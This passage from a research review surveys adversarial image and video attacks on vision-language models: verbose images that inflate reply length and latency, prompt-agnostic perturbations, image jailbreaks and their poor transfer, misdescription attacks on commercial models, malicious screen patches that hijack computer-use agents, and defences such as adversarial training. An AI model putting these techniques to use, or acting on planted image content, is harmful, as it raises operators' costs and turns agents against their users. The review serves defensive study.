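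The effect of these attacks also depends on the server software. SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, sets aside room for up to 4,096 future tokens when it accepts a request, so attackers can exhaust its budget sooner. On SGLang with Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM alone pushed the average wait to 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds for the team's own attack.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that verbose images would have to arrive in large numbers to disturb other users, although they did not test images. They filled the memory with replies of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, whereas replies to the verbose images in the main experiments hit a cap of 512. Sharing a server probably also reduces the energy used by each extra token, because one pass through the model's weights serves many replies. In that case, a verbose image would need more than 220 uses to break even. The operator would still pay for every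 unwanted token, even if other users did not have to wait.

The same study offers some evidence for length limits. Llama-3.1-8B ran with a maximum context of 8,192 tokens and tended to end its replies early. Under every attack on it, other users waited no longer than usual for a first token, though later tokens slowed from 32 milliseconds each to as much as 58. Even so, Wang and colleagues agree that strict limits sacrifice too much usefulness to be a lasting solution.

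### From images to video

Video-based models take a series of frames and combine their features before the language model starts writing. *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the attack to these models. It kept the first two losses and replaced the third with one that makes the features of different frames less alike. Neighbouring frames normally show similar scenes, which helps a model produce a short description, and the new loss removes that consistency.

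The team tested three models on 500 videos from each of two collections, using eight frames per video. The average reply length rose to 4.04 times the original on one collection and 4.14 times on the other. On the first collection, VideoChat-2's replies went from 14 tokens to 166. Video-LLaMA's went from 60 to 180, barely more than the 173 that NICGSlowDown achieved.

In further tests on VideoChat-2, the end-of-sequence loss alone produced 28 tokens, compared with 120 for the uncertainty loss and 92 for the new frame loss. The team also turned eight frames into separate verbose images and joined them into a video, which produced 105 tokens. Optimising the frames together was clearly better, but the image attack carried over to video to some extent.

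In *VIDDoS*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) applied the verbose images method to frames of driving and question-answering videos, and it did no better than random noise on any of three newer models. This result is hard to compare with the earlier, much more favourable one because the models and tasks differ, and many of the questions called for only a yes or no. Tang and colleagues also left out the most relevant competitor, the verbose videos of 2024.

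Their own attack needs no new optimisation for each video because the attacker trains one small square patch in advance and pastes it into a corner of every frame. The training pushes the model towards a long, repetitive target text and penalises "Yes", "No" and the end-of-sequence token at the start of the reply. On a set of driving videos, Video-LLaVA's replies grew from 2 tokens to 411, which gives the paper's headline increase of more than 205 times. On general questions, its replies grew from an average of 31 tokens to 463, an increase of only about 15 times.

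The patch also replaces a block of 96 by 96 pixels outright, whereas verbose images change every pixel slightly. When Tang and colleagues limited the patch to small changes in the existing pixels, the model Qwen3-VL wrote its usual 2 tokens. When the patch fully replaced the pixels, it wrote 173. The attack seems to depend on a patch that a person could see, although the paper describes it as inconspicuous. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the paper's results for Qwen3-VL on the same driving videos range from 173 tokens in one experiment to 487 in another.

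Tang and colleagues then simulated a driver-assistance system that asks the model whether a human should take the wheel. The system waits for each reply to finish before handling the next question, so delays accumulate. If each reply takes 11.5 seconds and a new question arrives every 2 seconds, the first answer comes 11.5 seconds after its question, the second 21 seconds after and the third 30.5 seconds after. The simulation allows a driver 2.72 seconds to regain control, and delays of 11.5 seconds or more would use up any realistic safety margin. However, a system that needs only a yes or no could stop the model after a few tokens and hand control to the driver if no valid answer had appeared.

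## Whether the attacks reach other models, and what stops them

To use CroPA or verbose images against a commercial service, an attacker would have to make the image on an open model and rely on it transferring to the service's model. Both 2024 papers tested how well their images transfer between open models.

### Transfer in the 2024 experiments

CroPA rarely transferred between models. Luo and colleagues took images that made BLIP-2 answer "unknown" and tested them on InstructBLIP, a closely related model that uses a different language model. InstructBLIP gave that answer 8% of the time, compared with 86% for BLIP-2. The rate in the other direction was 6%. Most of the successes came from requests for a category or a caption, while the rates on general questions were 0% and 1%. The rate was close to zero between models with very different architectures, and also when the team tested the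 perturbations on different photographs.

The privacy experiments of Bai and colleagues and the 2025 replication reported higher transfer rates, but both counted any changed or wrong answer as a success. A transferred CroPA image can therefore change another model's answer fairly often, but it rarely produces the answer the attacker chose.

Verbose images have an easier goal, since any long reply will do. They transferred better, though unevenly. Gao and colleagues measured these average reply lengths on MS-COCO, in tokens:

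| Model writing the reply | Original image | Image made for BLIP | Image made for BLIP-2 | Image made for InstructBLIP | Image made for MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 15 | – | – |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 36 | 227 | 140 | 141 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 92 | 109 | 140 | 100 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 229 | 297 | 271 | 321 |

The table omits two results for BLIP because the published figures are probably wrong. The paper lists replies of 63 tokens in 2.8 seconds and 49 tokens in 10.2 seconds. But BLIP wrote 319 tokens in 5.1 seconds on its own verbose images, so 49 tokens should take less than a second. Both pairs of figures closely match what InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 produced for ordinary photographs, which suggests a mix-up between models.

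MiniGPT-4 was the easiest model to affect. Images made for BLIP-2 affected it almost as much as images made for MiniGPT-4 itself, probably in part because MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both reuse BLIP-2's image encoder, so a perturbation reaches their language models in a similar form. The shared encoder cannot be the whole explanation, because images made for BLIP, which has a different encoder, also made MiniGPT-4 write five times its usual length. The older sponge attack also had a large effect on MiniGPT-4, while random noise had none. The model may be prone to long replies once an optimised perturbation disturbs its input.

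### Harmful replies and false descriptions

A much larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025), tested a more dangerous kind of attack, in which an image makes a model give useful answers to harmful requests. The study covered more than 40 open models. An image optimised against one model always worked on that model but had little or no effect on any other. This was true even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had received safety training. Images that worked on eight models at once still failed on every model outside the group.

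The team then looked for conditions that would make transfer easier. It attacked one model and tested the images on three others that had the same starting weights but had received extra training data. On those three, the judge's score for harmful and useful replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the attacked model. Images also partly worked on later checkpoints of the same model, but the effect faded as training continued. Training a model in two stages instead of one was enough to prevent transfer.

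Attacking a larger group of models that closely resembled the target did improve transfer. A company that lightly adapts a public model may therefore be more exposed than one that trains its own, because attackers can obtain near copies of the adapted model. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable images of this kind in a serious search, but they do not claim that such images are impossible.

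Attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture transfer far better. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered photographs so that commercial models would describe something else. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, they reported success rates of 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1 and 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At a limit of 8/255, the rates fell to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that reason before answering were no harder to fool than their counterparts that don't. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning takes place only in text, while both versions process images similarly.

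The criterion for success was loose. The commercial model described both the altered photograph and the picture the attacker wanted it to see, and an attempt succeeded if the two descriptions had a similarity score above 0.3. The team also listed several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's description matched at least one keyword 82% of the time but all of them 13% of the time. The models usually reported some of the false content but seldom the whole scene. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current services.

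The two goals probably differ in difficulty because they depend on different parts of the model. To produce a false description, an attacker only has to make the image encoder's output resemble its output for another object. Encoders trained on different data still recognise many of the same objects, and the language model then describes what it receives as usual. To get a harmful reply, the attacker has to change how the language model behaves, and no ordinary picture means "answer this request". The perturbation therefore has to exploit details of one model's connecting module and language model, which another model is unlikely to share. CroPA's usual target has the same problem, because no natural picture would make a model answer "unknown" to every question.

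This explanation fits the results, but no one has tested it directly. The two studies differed in their models and scoring as well as their goals.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, examine why perturbations depend so heavily on the model used to make them, called the surrogate. They argue that a gradient contains information about the picture but also reflects peculiarities of the surrogate, which they call surrogate-specific bias. To show this, they computed perturbations from inputs with almost no content, such as random noise or the average of all the photographs in a dataset, and added them to real photographs. These perturbations still fooled the surrogate but lost more of their strength on models of other types than ordinary perturbations did.

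Reducing the influence of this bias improved transfer. On one image-search model of a different type from the surrogate, the attack's success rate rose from 57% to 70%. The attack also changed one word of the accompanying text, so the effect was not due to the image alone.

The paper's results for chat models are harder to interpret. Non-targeted attacks succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4o and 68% on Claude 3.5, compared with 59% and 53% for an earlier method. An attempt counted as a success if the model's description matched the picture less well than the average description of an unaltered picture. About half of all unaltered pictures would probably meet that condition. The rate for BLIP-2 was 10.5%, which is hard to explain when the condition is so easy to meet. Comparing the two methods directly is more informative. Excluding ties, the new method produced the worse-matching description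 for 62% of images on GPT-4o and 67% on Claude 3.5.

### Longer replies from newer models

*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) retested verbose images on several newer models. On MS-COCO photographs, the images lengthened replies by 84% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 60% on InternVL3-8B, 58% on LLaVA-1.5 and 4% on BLIP-Large. These increases are much smaller than the average of nearly eight times in the original paper, but the test conditions also differed. The perturbation could cover only 5% of the picture, whereas the original attack slightly changed every pixel. The models also always chose the most probable token instead of sampling.

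The newer models' replies also had less room to grow. Qwen3-VL normally wrote about 400 tokens, and the test capped replies at 1,024, so even a perfect attack could have added only about 154%. BLIP-Large's replies had much more room, since they were normally about 23 tokens long and the cap was 512. The tiny effect on that model is therefore better evidence that restricting the attack to a small area weakened it.

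Xing and colleagues also developed a black-box attack that needs only the model's finished replies. It lengthened replies by 133% on Qwen3-VL and 320% on InternVL3, where the average reply almost reached the cap. They report a 48% increase for BLIP-Large, although their average lengths imply about 32%. Larger models were harder to attack. With 500 requests per image, replies reached the cap in 92% of cases on the smallest Qwen3-VL model, which has 2 billion parameters, and in 36% on the 32-billion-parameter version.

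The same attack lengthened replies from three commercial services, by 82% on the model listed as ChatGPT-5, 42% on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 38% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Responses took 1.8 to 2.3 times as long as normal. Claude had the smallest increase in length but the largest in response time, so something other than the visible text, such as varying load on the service, may have affected the timings. The team sent each service at most 500 requests, so these results probably come from only a few pictures.

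Keeping a model's weights private therefore does not fully protect a service from attacks that raise its running cost. However, the commercial results do not show that verbose images transfer between models, because the attack used each service's own replies to search for a new image. That search requires hundreds of similar requests, which an operator could notice.

### Agents that act on what they see

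A misleading or overlong reply does limited harm if a person reads it before anything happens, but an agent may act without that check. Some agents control a computer by taking screenshots, deciding on the next step and operating the mouse and keyboard.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), including Torr, studied this risk in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches*. A malicious image patch is an altered region of the screen, such as part of a desktop background or a picture in a social media post. A patch that appeared in a screenshot could make the agent take a harmful action even when the user had asked for something harmless. The patches worked across different user requests and screen layouts. CroPA also works across prompts, but this ability matters more for agents because the same image can appear during many different tasks.

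Agents can also multiply the effect of long replies, because they call the model at every step. If a picture that stays on the screen adds 200 tokens to each reply, a task with 30 steps uses 6,000 extra tokens, and each step has to wait for the one before. According to Gu and colleagues, whether such delays cause a failure depends on the whole system, including how much spare time it has, whether delays build up, whether other users share its resources and what happens when an answer arrives late.

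### Changing the picture or the reply

The simplest defences alter the image before the model receives it. Luo and colleagues tried random rotation, which reduced CroPA's overall success rate only from 0.74 to 0.70. Multi-P's overall rate fell more, from 0.62 to 0.54. CroPA's rate for category requests fell from 0.70 to 0.61, but its rate for captions did not change. When Yu and colleagues tested random transformations against their own attack, its success rate fell by at most 4 percentage points.

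Transformations were more effective against the ChronoPatch attack on Qwen3-VL. Xing and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring, random resizing with padding, and reducing the number of distinct pixel values. The attack lengthened replies by 111% without a defence, and each defence reduced that increase to between 45% and 68%. Operators would also have to consider the effect on ordinary pictures, since blurring, for example, can make small print unreadable.

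Other defences change how the model writes. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. In tests with 100 pairs of clean and attacked images per model, it shortened the attacked replies by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. If the attacked replies had their usual average lengths, these cuts would leave about 510 tokens on Qwen3-VL and 340 on InternVL3, still above the normal 400 and 240. The penalty also changed 94 of Qwen3-VL's 100 ordinary replies and 51 of InternVL3's. Their average length fell by only 4% on Qwen3-VL and rose by only 7% on InternVL3, but these figures do not show whether the new replies were as accurate.

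Early stopping interferes less with normal writing because it acts only when recent text becomes too repetitive. Xing and colleagues checked the last 128 tokens and stopped a reply when at least 30% of the four-item sequences were repeats. This shortened attacked replies by 27% on Qwen3-VL and 36% on InternVL3. Ordinary replies had average repetition rates of 0.4% and 8%, so the rule probably wouldn't interrupt most of them, though it might cut off tables and lists. It stopped only 29 and 26 of the 100 attacked replies, because many of the others were long but not repetitive enough. It might stop even fewer replies to verbose images, since one of the three losses used to create those images rewards varied text.

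Any such limit has to take effect while the model is writing. Gu and colleagues distinguish between limiting the work that enters a computationally intensive stage and limiting the results that leave it. A filter that trims a finished reply shortens what the reader sees, but the operator has already used the computation needed to generate every token.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The rotation test used images that Luo and colleagues had made without accounting for rotation, and the repetition tests also used fixed attack images. Such experiments show how a defence handles existing images, but a real attacker may learn about the defence and prepare for it. An attacker who expects random rotation can search for an image that works on average across many angles, much as Multi-P searches for one that works across many prompts. An attacker who expects a check for repetition likewise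 has reason to aim for long, varied replies. A fair test therefore lets the attacker include the defence in the search.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR. Using attacks designed for each defence, they broke six completely and one partly. One of the six was random resizing with padding. The protected classifier's accuracy fell to zero against an attacker who took the random changes into account. Xing and colleagues later tried the same defence against ChronoPatch.

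Adversarial training, the method that Mądry and colleagues used to harden their classifiers, held up much better. It repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights to resist those attacks. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the image encoder of a vision-language model:

min over the new encoder's weights, max over δ, of ‖new encoder(x + δ) − original encoder(x)‖²

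Here x is an image and δ is a perturbation within the limit. The inner step finds the perturbation that moves the encoder's output furthest from its original value, and the outer step adjusts the encoder to bring the output back towards that value. Because the new encoder still gives nearly the same output for ordinary images, it can replace the old one without retraining the language model. With the new encoder, LLaVA resisted targeted attacks that had previously controlled its captions. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) instead connected a language model to encoders adversarially trained on much larger image collections, and reported greater robustness than this replacement method.

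Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and it protects mainly against the type and size of perturbation used in training. The Robust CLIP encoders were trained with perturbation limits of 2/255 and 4/255, while verbose images used 8/255 and most CroPA experiments used 16/255. ChronoPatch uses a different type of perturbation, making larger changes within a small area.
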